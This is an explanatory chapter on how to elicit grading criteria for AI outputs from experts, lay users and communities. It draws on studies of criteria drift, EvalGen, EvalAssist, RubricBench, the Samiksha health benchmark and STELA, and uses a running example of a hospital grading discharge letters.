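The hospital has decided that its pharmacists will say which mistakes in a letter are dangerous, but it still needs their answers in a form that other people can use for grading. A pharmacist who is simply asked may reply that a letter should be accurate, complete and clear, which is true but lets two graders disagree about the same letter. A pharmacist who has just read fifty of the system's letters will answer more precisely, but may no longer expect anything the system never does. It therefore makes sense to ask people both before and after they see outputs, and to record how their answers change.

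### A procedure in five steps

1. State criteria from the task alone. A few experts and a few users read the purpose and some typical cases, but no outputs. Working separately, they write down what a good output must contain and what it must avoid. The hospital would show them a patient's records and ask what the family doctor needs to know.
2. Grade a sample of outputs. Each person marks 20 to 30 outputs as acceptable or not, and gives a reason for every rejection. The sample should include difficult cases and, if possible, outputs from more than one system.
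3. Revise the criteria. The group compares the outputs it accepted with those it rejected, and looks for differences that the list doesn't mention. It notes the reason for every change and the output that prompted it.
4. Regrade the whole sample by the revised criteria, including the outputs that people graded first. If this leads to more changes, revise and regrade again.
5. Test the criteria on outputs that nobody in the group has seen. The experts say whether each one is acceptable overall, someone else applies the written criteria, and the group compares the verdicts.

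The result is a list of criteria without weights or pass marks, which have to be elicited with a different kind of question. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, but there is evidence for each step.

### Experts, users and models write different criteria

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had previously had help from a dietitian, tutor or teaching assistant. Each person worked on three tasks from one of the two fields, such as advising someone with Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel disease, or giving a hint to a student stuck on an equation. They spent about ten minutes per task writing criteria from the prompt alone. Then they read answers from three language models and spent about fifteen minutes revising their criteria or adding new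 ones. Five models went through the same two stages.

| Task | An expert's criterion | A lay user's criterion | A model's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a breakfast | Suggest cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% for fibre and for protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess in detail the added sugar in the cereal and its possible impact |
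| Advise a woman of 25 with Crohn's disease | Set a daily fluid goal, in ounces, of half the person's weight in pounds | Explain what the disease is and what it does | Offer clear, practical dietary advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease |
| Respond to a mistake in algebra | Say that the student divided instead of subtracting | Point out anything wrong and ask questions that re-teach it | Use suitable notation and step-by-step calculations |

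Anyone could check the dietitian's cereal criterion against the packet. The lay user wants all the information, but doesn't say what would make a cereal a bad choice. A long discussion of sugar could meet the model's criterion even if it reached the wrong conclusion.

Lay users also wrote more about cost, plain language and layout. These matter because correct advice is no use to someone who can't follow it or afford the food. But the lay users in the nutrition tasks wrote no criteria about whether a diet was safe, before or after reading the answers.

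Asking the dietitians for criteria before they read the answers produced some that the answers alone might not have suggested. At that stage, each dietitian wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about questions the system should ask the person, for example about their dietary history. They added an average of only 0.6 more after reading the answers, and the models wrote none at either stage. The dietitians had no need to repeat criteria they had already written, so the drop doesn't mean they had changed their minds. But a question that the system fails to ask is easy to miss when reading three finished answers.

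Reading the answers also helped the dietitians write criteria. Beforehand, they wrote none about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. They also added criteria in response to mistakes. Few people would think to list every bad diet in advance, but when one model recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, the dietitian added a criterion excluding the paleo diet and carb cycling.

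Some of the new criteria from experts contradicted those from models. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, while a model's criterion required a breakdown of the next steps. A dietitian ruled out the term "glycemic index", but a model's criterion required an explanation of how the index relates to refined grains. In both cases the model's criterion required a fuller answer, while the expert considered what the reader could use. Experts can also contradict each other. One teacher wanted no description of the discriminant, a part of the quadratic formula, and another wanted its implications included. Resolving disagreements between experts takes other methods.

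The study shows that such differences occur, but it had too few participants to show how common they are. Nine of the ten lay users had a university degree, and those who judged the algebra answers were former students, so they may not have wanted what a struggling fifteen-year-old wants. The models date from 2024 and got minimal instructions, so current ones would probably write better criteria. Szymanski and colleagues also didn't test whether anybody's criteria led to more reliable grades.

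They recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any outputs, and again afterwards if there is money for it. They would collect users' criteria during ordinary usability tests, and have models write routine checks from the prompt. Unlike their approach, the procedure above also asks users beforehand, because waiting could lose some of their criteria and save little. In the nutrition tasks, lay users wrote an average of 1.8 criteria each about layout before they saw an answer, while the dietitians wrote none.

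### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) used the name *criteria drift* for changes in a grader's criteria that come from seeing and grading outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they watched nine people who build software with language models use a tool called EvalGen. The system under test had to identify up to three well-known people or things in a tweet and describe each in one sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to put together a set of checks for its outputs.

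Shankar and colleagues saw two kinds of drift. Participants added criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants required everything the system picked out to be a proper noun, the name of a particular person or thing. At first they rejected any output that contained even one item that wasn't. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to accept those in which most of the items were proper nouns. Five of the nine participants showed both kinds of drift.

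Sometimes the outputs showed that a criterion had never been clear. The system had instructions not to extract hashtags, but it might drop the symbol from "#Nike" in a tweet and list "Nike". One participant didn't want "Nike" in the list, while another accepted it as long as the symbol was gone. Both had the same written criterion and the same automatic check, which looked only for the symbol. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

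This is the main reason to grade a sample before settling the criteria. The two participants who graded before choosing any criteria found it very useful. Another participant, who hadn't, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The sample size in the procedure comes partly from that remark, so it's only a starting point.

Regrading matters because early grades can distort later ones. One participant twice rejected an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. If a team revises its criteria without regrading earlier outputs, its grades will follow two different standards.

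When revising, it helps to compare outputs that got different grades. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a more recent tool called Attune, argues that besides discovering criteria in the outputs, the grader needs to find out which criteria the outputs with the same score share and which ones separate them from the rest. If the good and the bad letters all have clear headings, the headings can't be why the bad ones were rejected.

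Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. A study of nine people in one short session can't establish this for every task, and there is evidence that criteria written in advance can work well. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), human experts wrote short lists of yes-or-no criteria for a large set of requests, without seeing any answers. Language models then used these criteria to choose the better of two answers, and matched the human choice about 27 percentage points more often than when they wrote their own criteria. But two experts worked on each list, a senior reviewer merged their versions, and the team checked some of the lists against answers afterwards. Each list also covered only one request. The hospital needs one list for thousands of letters, so its list is more likely to miss something.

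### How EvalGen turns grades into checks

EvalGen produces automatic checks so that nobody has to read every output. A language model reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, a model writes several candidate checks. Some are short programs, for criteria such as a word limit, and others are instructions for a language model to judge something vaguer, such as tone. While EvalGen runs the candidates, the user gives some of the outputs a thumbs up or down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check whose results best match these grades.

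To measure agreement, it uses two numbers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{bad outputs that fail at least one check}}{\text{all bad outputs}}$$

$$\text{false failure rate} = \frac{\text{good outputs that fail at least one check}}{\text{all good outputs}}$$

The user's grades determine which outputs are good and which are bad. A check that rejected everything would have a perfect coverage of 100%, but also a false failure rate of 100%. EvalGen therefore combines coverage *c* and the false failure rate *f* into a single score, which is high only if the checks catch bad outputs and spare good ones:

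$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2c(1-f)}{c + (1-f)}$$

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without asking anyone. In one test, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 products for an online shop, and two of the researchers judged 49 of the descriptions bad. The last row of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| | EvalGen | SPADE |
|---|---|---|
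| Number of checks | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 39% | 39% |
| Share of bad descriptions among those that pass every check | 30% | 45% |

SPADE's checks were nearly useless as a filter, because 49% of the descriptions were bad before filtering. One check searched for particular phrases, such as "never order", to catch negative remarks about a product. EvalGen instead had a language model judge whether the whole description was positive. EvalGen's four checks still rejected 20 of the 51 good descriptions and accepted 13 bad ones, so the shop would still need someone to read the descriptions.

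The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of human input, because the two tools select their checks differently. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves and probably knew the task better than most users would. In a second test, on summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, EvalGen used human input and needed only three checks to SPADE's five, but both caught only a third of the bad summaries.

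A thumbs down in EvalGen shows that something is wrong with an output, but not which criterion it failed. Several participants wanted to grade each criterion separately or explain their rejections, which is why the procedure includes asking for reasons.

Coverage and the false failure rate are just as useful for testing criteria that people apply by hand. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists read 40 new letters and reject ten. A colleague who has only the written criteria rejects nine of those ten, and three of the other 30. The criteria have a coverage of 90% and a false failure rate of 10%. With only ten bad letters, the true coverage could be as low as about 60%, so the hospital should test more letters before relying on the criteria. It should also find out why the pharmacists rejected the one letter that the colleague accepted.

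### Is drift learning or accommodation?

Someone who changes a criterion after seeing outputs may have learned something about the task or about what they need, or may have adjusted their standard to fit whatever the system produces. The participants who began to accept outputs with "most" items as proper nouns could have realised that an occasional ordinary noun did no harm, or they could just have been tired of rejecting outputs. In the second case, the system became acceptable to them even though it had not improved.

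Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would ever fully settle. They compare graders to courts, which work out what counts as obscene as new cases arrive, and they don't think this makes the judgments irrational. The comparison is helpful, but courts hear cases about many publishers. A grader who sees only one system's outputs is like a court that learns what obscenity is from one publisher's books. Including outputs from other systems or from people makes graders less likely to accommodate their criteria to that one system.

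Szymanski and colleagues raise the same worry about their own results. After reading the same answers, experts, lay users and models began to write similar criteria, often about features of those answers. For example, one answer opened with the judgement that a product was a poor choice, and a dietitian then wrote that answers should state right away whether a product is ideal. Szymanski and colleagues compare this pattern to overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data, though the dietitian may have recognised a good idea.

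The reason for changing a criterion is often the best clue to whether the change is justified. Suppose a hospital's criteria require a letter to name every medicine that doctors stopped, and the system keeps leaving out vitamins. If family doctors say they don't need to know about vitamins, the hospital can reasonably relax the criterion. If the only reason is that most letters would otherwise fail, it should keep the criterion and record the failures. Changes that make a criterion easier to meet deserve more suspicion than additions, particularly if the people proposing them want the project to go ahead.

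Evaluators can also measure drift by including some old outputs in a later round. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses this method with AI-written research ideas that people rated in two waves. The same control idea appeared in both, so any change in its rating had to come from the raters. If the average rating of the hospital's letters rose by 0.7 points after an update, and the rating of the old letters used as controls rose by 0.5, only about 0.2 points would reflect better letters. The controls wouldn't show whether the raters had learned or accommodated, so the hospital would still need to ask for their reasons.

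### Two studies of teams at work

In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied 15 practitioners at IBM who wrote criteria for a language model to apply. The participants judged summaries of a news article, answers from a staff helpdesk and an email about an office Christmas party, and could rewrite their criteria until they were satisfied. When they graded outputs one at a time, their most common change was to make a criterion more specific (37% of changes).

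The criteria were often too specific. One participant required a summary to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and the date. Ashktorab and colleagues found that such criteria worked for summaries of one article but did not generalise to others. The participants could easily have missed this, because the criteria matched the outputs in front of them. The test on unseen outputs is meant to catch this problem, so those outputs need to come from different cases; for the hospital, forty letters about hip replacements wouldn't be enough.

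The study also shows that a criterion like "the email is inclusive" can hide disagreement unless people spell out what they mean by it. For the party email, some participants wanted it to mention every holiday, from Hanukkah to Diwali, and others wanted it to mention none. Another participant took "inclusive" to be about money and required the gift budget to stay within $40.

In some cases, participants changed their verdicts to match the language model's after reading its explanation. One said that the model had applied their criterion more accurately than they had, and had revealed gaps in a quick assessment. Participants may learn from these explanations, but a fluent explanation can also persuade someone who was right the first time. It's safer for people to record their verdicts before they see the model's. In 35% of the 131 evaluations, a model's verdict changed when the options appeared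 in a different order. These models were much older than today's, but the check is easy enough to repeat with any new one.

EvalAssist lets people either grade outputs one at a time or compare them in pairs. Seven participants preferred grading one at a time, four preferred comparing pairs, and the rest said it depends. One participant pointed out that a ranking still puts one output first when all of them are bad. Grading one at a time therefore has a clear advantage for deciding whether a system is good enough.

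Experts' time is usually the scarcest resource. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small university team dealt with this while building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. Szymanski spent twelve weeks with the team in 2025. The developers drafted criteria from advice they found online, but considered them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts, who edited the draft and compared the chatbot's answers with a language model's scores.

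The experts made only minor edits. Some found it hard to remember to judge the criteria and not the chatbot. They also couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores, and one expert suggested making this possible. Another wanted to see the criteria beforehand, so they had time to relate them to their own work. Sending experts the task in advance, and asking for their criteria before showing them the draft criteria, would give them that time without steering them towards the developers' ideas.

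The team then asked experts to grade whole conversations, but this was so tedious that the developers took over. The developers felt they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. A team can check that belief by having a developer and an expert separately grade the same twenty outputs. It can also save the experts' time by keeping sessions short and giving them only the criteria that need their knowledge.

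When nearly every answer got a perfect score on a criterion, the team tended to question whether it mattered. As one developer explained, "maybe that criterion is not important". This would be a mistake in most tests of adequacy. Such a criterion doesn't help to choose between two models, which was one of the team's aims, but it may still be essential. For example, if none of the hospital's test letters contains a tenfold overdose, that is a good result, but the hospital still needs to check for overdoses.

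### Can a language model replace the expert?

Language models are useful for starting a list of criteria. Eight of the nine participants in the EvalGen study were pleasantly surprised by the tool's suggestions, and one said that they helped with writer's block. The risk is that people accept a plausible list and stop thinking. A participant who had graded outputs first said that some of their own rules couldn't have come from the prompt. Experts should therefore write their own criteria before they see a model's, and then use the model's list to check for anything they forgot.

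RubricBench gives the best indication of what models leave out. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between requirements that a request states and those it only implies. Someone who wants a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the request doesn't mention them. Models were good at checking stated requirements, but often failed to come up with the implied ones. When they used their own criteria, they chose the better answer about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models would do better on an ordinary sample, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked difficult pairs of answers. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Letting the models compute for longer didn't close the gap.

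Other work from 2026 supports this. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by humans, *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models captured some of the general intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that a model's criteria are fairly consistent with each other but differ a lot from those of other models. If the hospital replaced the model that wrote its criteria, it might change its standard without meaning to.

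Models do better when they apply criteria that an expert has written. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, with criteria for grading the answers. Before seeing any outputs, the experts listed what a correct answer must contain. After reading each answer, they added penalties for its errors. This is a good way to combine the two stages, because every model must meet the same requirements and the experts can still penalize errors they didn't expect.

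One question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000- and 10,000-dinar notes, which are named for their colours, red and green. One model gave a word for 250 dinars, so the expert wrote a penalty for that error.

Five leading models from the first half of 2026 then graded the answers by the experts' criteria. On average, their scores differed from the experts' by 10 to 13 percentage points, and four of the five were too lenient. All five did worse on questions about culture than on questions about language. These results may overstate how well the models grade, because the list of penalties identified the errors the expert had found, so the models didn't have to find them on their own. But only one expert graded each answer, so some of the differences may come from the expert's mistakes.

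Even clear criteria leave room for disagreement. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, compared a model's grades with human ones on 819 decisions about whether a student's chemistry answer met a criterion. The grades matched on 78.0% of the decisions, and on 80.7% when the model also had five graded examples. They also used two models to grade research reports from three AI systems. Both models ranked the systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant for only one of the graders. A buyer's confidence that the top system was better would therefore have depended on which grader they used.

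Newer models may well grade better than these. An organisation can test this on its own task by having experts grade a random sample of the outputs the model graded, and by counting separately how often the model was too lenient on serious errors. If the model agrees with the experts on word limits but misses wrong doses, it can check word limits while pharmacists check doses.

### Signs that the elicitation has failed

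Criteria that merely repeat the prompt don't capture the experts' knowledge. For example, "Offers advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease" adds almost nothing to a request for such advice. Someone who knows nothing about the field can check how common this is by writing criteria from the prompt alone and comparing them with the experts'. Expert criteria that closely match the novice's are fine as routine checks, but writing them didn't require expertise.

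Grades that contradict the criteria are also a warning. If a pharmacist rejects a letter that meets every criterion, a criterion is probably missing. If a pharmacist accepts a letter that fails one, the criterion may be too strict, or the pharmacist may not be using it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who merged several criteria into a few intuitive judgements, and were impressed by long answers with many references even when the references weren't credible. If a grader's scores for accuracy, depth and clarity always rise and fall together, the grader may not be judging them separately.

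A round of grading with no revisions doesn't prove that the criteria were right from the start. The graders may have been tired, or unsure whether they were allowed to change anything. The hospital can check by adding a few letters with planted mistakes, including some that the criteria don't cover, such as a correct list of medicines for the wrong patient. If the pharmacists accept these letters, they aren't reading closely enough. If they reject them but don't revise the criteria, they haven't understood that revising is part of the job.

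## Eliciting criteria from communities and the public

A pharmacist can read a written criterion and say whether it is what they meant, but the hospital's patients can't do this as a group. If the hospital wants the patients' standard too, because they suffer from the mistakes, someone has to choose which patients to ask and turn their answers into criteria that a grader can use. Whoever does this has a lot of influence over a standard that supposedly belongs to the patients.

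How the hospital should recruit patients depends on what it wants to learn. To discover criteria that nobody has thought of, it needs a varied group, so it should invite extra patients who don't share a language with the staff. To find out how many patients hold a criterion, it needs a random sample. It also has to pay participants, or it will mostly hear from people who can give up an afternoon without pay.

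Suppose a patient says that a letter "made me sound like a nuisance". The hospital could turn this into the criterion "the letter is polite", or "the letter doesn't use words that cast doubt on what the patient reported, such as 'claims'". The second is much easier to apply consistently, but it may not be what the patient meant, so the patient should see it before anyone uses it. The hospital should also say in advance whether it will follow the patients' criteria or only consider them.

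### A health benchmark built in India

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot of Samiksha, a benchmark for health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Three organisations ran the pilot between June and August 2025: Karya, which pays people in low-income communities for data work; the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that brings public input into AI; and Microsoft Research India.

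The researchers began with five civil society organisations that work on health: ARMMAN, Eka Care, iLab, KHPT and KhushiBaby. Four had already deployed chatbots. Each organisation chose a representative, and the researchers interviewed these representatives about what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. Two organisations also shared real questions from their chatbots, with the users' consent. The researchers sorted their notes into eight topics, such as maternal health and care of older relatives, and added a ninth for everything else.

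Karya then recruited 15 native speakers, five for each language, who wrote 810 questions they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. One question was whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children, as a friend had said. Another was what to do when the older women at home say a newborn should be breastfed immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it. A third was how to complain about a health centre that demands money for everything.

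The examples workers received also influenced what they wrote. An example about snakebites led to several questions about rat bites. The workers tended to write about less urgent problems than people face in practice. They adapted 260 real chatbot questions into each language, which might have corrected this, but many made little sense outside the original conversation, so the team didn't use them to test the models.

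Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also worked on the questions, graded three models' answers to the 810 questions. They chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for each of four criteria: clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, apparent accuracy, and completeness without excessive length. They also compared answers in pairs and recorded the reasons for their choices. They had no reference answers to grade against, partly because experts would have needed a lot of time to write them and partly because many questions had no single correct answer.

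The graders liked Qwen3 best and Llama 3.1 least, with the Indian model Sarvam-M in between. Two language models also graded the answers and gave nearly all of them top marks. These two judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hamna and colleagues found that people penalised missing information, subtle errors and awkward language that the model judges tended to overlook. However, the human graders weren't health experts and said accuracy was hard to judge, so their disagreement with the models doesn't show that they were right about the medicine.

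### What the organisations asked for

The five organisations gave the researchers more specific advice than the four criteria suggest.

| What the organisations wanted from an answer | Closest criterion in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Begin by asking for missing details | None |
| Consider the user's family and social situation | None |
| Reassure people without prescribing or diagnosing too early | None |
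| Use relatable, accessible language | Clarity and fluency |
| Inform people without overwhelming them | Completeness and conciseness |

Hamna and colleagues simplified the advice because each test had only one question and one answer, and because the graders weren't experts. These reasons are sensible, but a developer could have written the same four criteria without talking to anyone. An answer that began by asking how many weeks pregnant the user was might even have lost points for being incomplete. The communities therefore influenced the pilot's questions much more than its criteria.

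A developer's benchmark made of multiple-choice questions from medical exams would miss everything in the table, but OpenAI's HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, does test whether models ask for missing context. The family situation is easier to overlook. One of the pilot's example questions comes from someone whose gynaecologist tells her mother everything. Listing other gynaecologists would be medically fine, but it wouldn't help her switch without an argument at home.

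The organisations also disagreed with one another. One liked reassuring, slightly optimistic answers that direct people to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. They reported that community health workers preferred short answers and patients preferred longer ones. The researchers combined these preferences into one rubric, so a clinic can't tell from the scores which model suits its health workers and which suits its patients.

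### The larger version

*Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) extended the benchmark to 23,785 questions in 11 languages, covering health, law, education and finance. It also asked graders to say whether they would trust an answer completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to check it, instead of judging its accuracy. This is easier for someone without medical training, but a confident wrong answer can also win people's trust.

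A new criterion was whether the answer showed an understanding of the grader's local context. The 14 models graded by people differed more on this criterion than on any other, with a gap of 0.30 between the best and worst on a scale from 1 to 3. One answer to a question in Bengali about paying electricity bills recommended payment apps from Bangladesh, although the question came from India. The models hadn't been told where the user lived, so the best response might have been to ask, which is what the health organisations had wanted from the start.

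The team also held workshops with 11 experts from six organisations, who suggested much more specific criteria. The health experts said that a chatbot telling someone to get urgent medical help shouldn't also suggest yoga or home remedies, because people who fear a diagnosis may use these as a reason to delay. An expert from Nagaland, in India's north-east, objected that the models kept recommending careers in technology, when many young people there want to move to a city and train in beauty and spa work. A grader could easily check an answer for home remedies, but the published scores use only the broader criteria.

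### Small groups: STELA

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) drew criteria from small discussions instead. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the team at Google DeepMind held eight online groups with 44 people in the United States, with two groups each for women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asians. Participants spent about half an hour rating sample conversations with a chatbot and 90 minutes discussing them, and received $150 each.

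Experts on hateful speech suggested themes, a language model generated conversations on those themes, and the researchers picked borderline cases. In one case, a chatbot tells a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry rule out a scholarship. Participants objected that the chatbot was jumping to conclusions and could discourage someone from applying.

Two of the researchers turned such comments into rules. For example, when a participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged similar rules from different groups, which left 38. Four outside experts checked these against what participants had said, but the participants did not check them.

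Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 community rules with early rules that developers had written for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the category labels on the community rules, 4% of those on Sparrow's rules, and none of those on Claude's or Llama 2's. Preventing harm accounted for 11% of the labels on the community rules and 30% to 73% of those on the developers' rules, depending on the model.

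Much of this difference could come from the choice of conversations. Most were about stereotypes, which lead people to ask for impartiality. The researchers had also left out very toxic examples to protect participants, which gave them less reason to propose rules against toxic content. The agreement between groups is more informative, because all four wanted factual claims to come with reliable sources even though they had discussed different conversations.

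Some of the rules would work as criteria unchanged, such as not assuming anything about users that they haven't said. Others require a difficult judgment from the grader. One requires several perspectives on political issues but also a clear note if one side has "a much stronger factual basis", which the grader must decide. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that graders may struggle to interpret such rules, and that nobody yet knows whether community rules prevent more harm than developers' rules do.

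### Surveys and online deliberation

Larger groups can show how widely people share a view, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the depth of exchange typically declines as the number of participants grows. Online tools such as Pol.is and Remesh are meant to reduce this problem. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* explains that users submit statements and vote on other people's, and software then finds groups with similar opinions and points of agreement.

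Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used GPT-4 to turn points of agreement into policy clauses, which experts and the public helped to refine before a final vote. This added step brings the result closer to a set of criteria. It also gives participants a chance that STELA's participants didn't have, to correct how their points of agreement were translated.

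*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, describes a deliberation among about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives that produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for political bias. The project reports "over 70% consensus" across political groups on what counts as bias, but doesn't explain the figure. It matters a lot whether 70% of people in each group accepted every criterion, or whether the groups agreed on 70% of the criteria and disagreed about the rest.

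Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the same subject but defined the standard themselves. They consider an answer on a controversial issue neutral if it gets as much approval as possible from people with opposing views, with a balance between the groups. They then collected 208,152 ratings of AI answers from 7,434 people. Participants' approval is part of the definition, so no one has to translate their comments into criteria. But approval doesn't measure accuracy, and a true answer could annoy both sides. Several of STELA's participants insisted that politeness should never override the truth.

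Other projects collect only opinions. CIP's Global Dialogues involved more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries in 2025. One finding was that 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but an evaluator can't use that to grade an output. Participants also wanted AI systems to offer explanations and recourse, which is closer to a criterion but still not specific enough. For a hiring tool, an evaluator might turn it into "every rejected applicant learns the main reason and how to appeal".

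For the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI law in October 2025. The organisers compared the results with control groups. Lawmakers can learn from the results what people think after a discussion, but this deliberation, too, wasn't designed to produce criteria for testing a system.

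| Project | Participants | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Samiksha pilot | 5 organisations, 15 question writers, 23 graders | Test questions, and advice that researchers turned into four criteria |
| STELA | 44 people | Comments that researchers turned into 38 rules |
| CIP on political bias | About 1,000 people | 400 prompts and 107 criteria |
| Stray and colleagues | 7,434 people | Ratings by a standard that researchers defined |
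| Global Dialogues | Over 10,000 people | Opinions |
| Stanford deliberation | 254 people | Opinions about a law |

Communities can also write tests without waiting for researchers to consult them. *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), argues that a few experts can't cover every use of AI, and that people need tools to test their own. One of its examples is support networks for domestic violence victims in Mexico, which need to know whether a system can offer suitable counselling in Spanish. CIP built a platform, Weval, for such tests. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, CIP worked with local groups to test models on practical civic questions. Most models gave generic answers, often even when the prompt described the local context.

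The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* makes the related claim that users are the first to notice when a model doesn't fit their culture. This is plausible for problems with language and customs, but less so for a wrong drug dose.

### When participation is only a token

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as tokenism when people can speak but have no assurance that those in power will act on what they say. Sloane, Moss and colleagues applied a similar criticism to machine learning in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warning of "participation-washing", in which a company involves people mainly to make its system look legitimate. They also noted that many people contribute to AI through unpaid or unrecognised work.

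*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes real opportunities in participation but warns that it can be extractive. A developer may get better data from a community and give it little in return. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar worry about "diversity-washing". A speech system can be trained on recordings of people who stutter and still serve them badly. For people who communicate through a speech device, the paper proposes asking users what they meant to convey and listeners what they understood, and judging the gap by criteria that the user defines.

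Three of STELA's researchers also co-wrote *Power to the People?*, and the STELA team accepts part of the criticism. It says its process was not "fully participatory", since participants didn't propose rules or use the chatbot directly. But there are good reasons to limit what participants do. The Indian health organisations were keen to help and could manage a few sessions of about an hour, but they had no capacity to write model answers or grade outputs. That justifies giving them less work, but it doesn't justify giving them less authority, since an hour is enough to read a page of draft criteria and reject the bad ones.

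Bergman and colleagues also warn that relying only on the public could produce rules that conflict with human rights. Anyone who overrules participants on these grounds should publish the rejected criterion and explain why.

A more modest defence of consultation is that it is useful even if participants control nothing. Without Samiksha's workers, the question about the health centre's demands for money would probably not be in any benchmark. That makes the consultation good research, but it doesn't entitle a developer to say that the community set the standard.

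A reader can judge participation by what participants were able to change:

- *The questions.* Samiksha's workers wrote the test questions themselves. In STELA, the researchers asked the first group from each community which themes were missing, and used the answers to prepare for the second.
- *The pass mark.* Neither project had one. In Samiksha's larger version, graders who compared two answers said that both were bad 23.8% of the time, so even the better answer often wasn't good enough.
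- *The decision.* It helps to ask what would have happened if participants had rejected the system. CIP says that its evaluations influenced developers' release planning in 2025, but its review doesn't name a release that anyone delayed or cancelled.

Publishing a list of participants' suggestions and what happened to each would make all of this easier to check. In the hospital, patients could see that their comment about "claims" became a criterion and that their request for shorter letters was rejected because the family doctors needed the details.

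### What it costs

None of these projects reports a full budget, but some published payments allow a rough estimate. Samiksha's pilot paid 10 rupees for each question written or adapted and 20 rupees for each grading task. If one person graded each answer and each pair of answers once, the total would be about 113,000 rupees, or $1,300 at roughly 87 rupees to the dollar. At the same rates, the larger version's questions and 150,000 human assessments would cost about $37,000. STELA paid its participants $6,600 in total.

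The real costs were higher, since these figures leave out recruitment, training, software and researchers' salaries. The pilot's coordinators tutored workers individually because many found it hard to write questions from scratch. The civil society organisations received nothing in either version of Samiksha, so they bore part of the cost. Hamna and colleagues say they plan to pay the organisations as the work expands.

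### Would other people have given different criteria?

Small groups can easily miss a concern. If one in ten people in a community would raise it, a random group of 11 has about a 31% chance of including no one who would raise it (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). STELA had 9 to 12 people from each community. It did not aim for statistical replication and expects the exact views to vary, but it says other researchers could check the main themes.

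A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people would estimate a figure such as 70% to within about three percentage points. But that precision applies only to the question the organisers asked, and only if the people who agreed to take part resemble those who didn't. Discussion adds uncertainty, because a different group might hear different arguments. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes DeliberationBench, which compares the way chatbots change people's views with the way organised public deliberation changes them. Its makers say they have to assume another random sample wouldn't have changed its views in dramatically different ways.

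In Samiksha, when two people judged the same outputs, the rankings from each set of judgements had the same top three models, though graders disagreed more about those in the middle. This suggests that the top of the ranking doesn't depend much on which of Karya's workers did the grading. It doesn't show that other workers or organisations would have chosen the same criteria.

The method of collecting judgments can affect the results more than the choice of participants. Bhat and colleagues found that GPT-5 came last of 14 models when people graded answers one at a time, but second when they compared answers in pairs. The graders thought its answers were long, full of jargon and not local enough, and they were asked directly about such faults when grading answers individually. When comparing two answers, they may have cared more about something else, or the other answer may have been worse.

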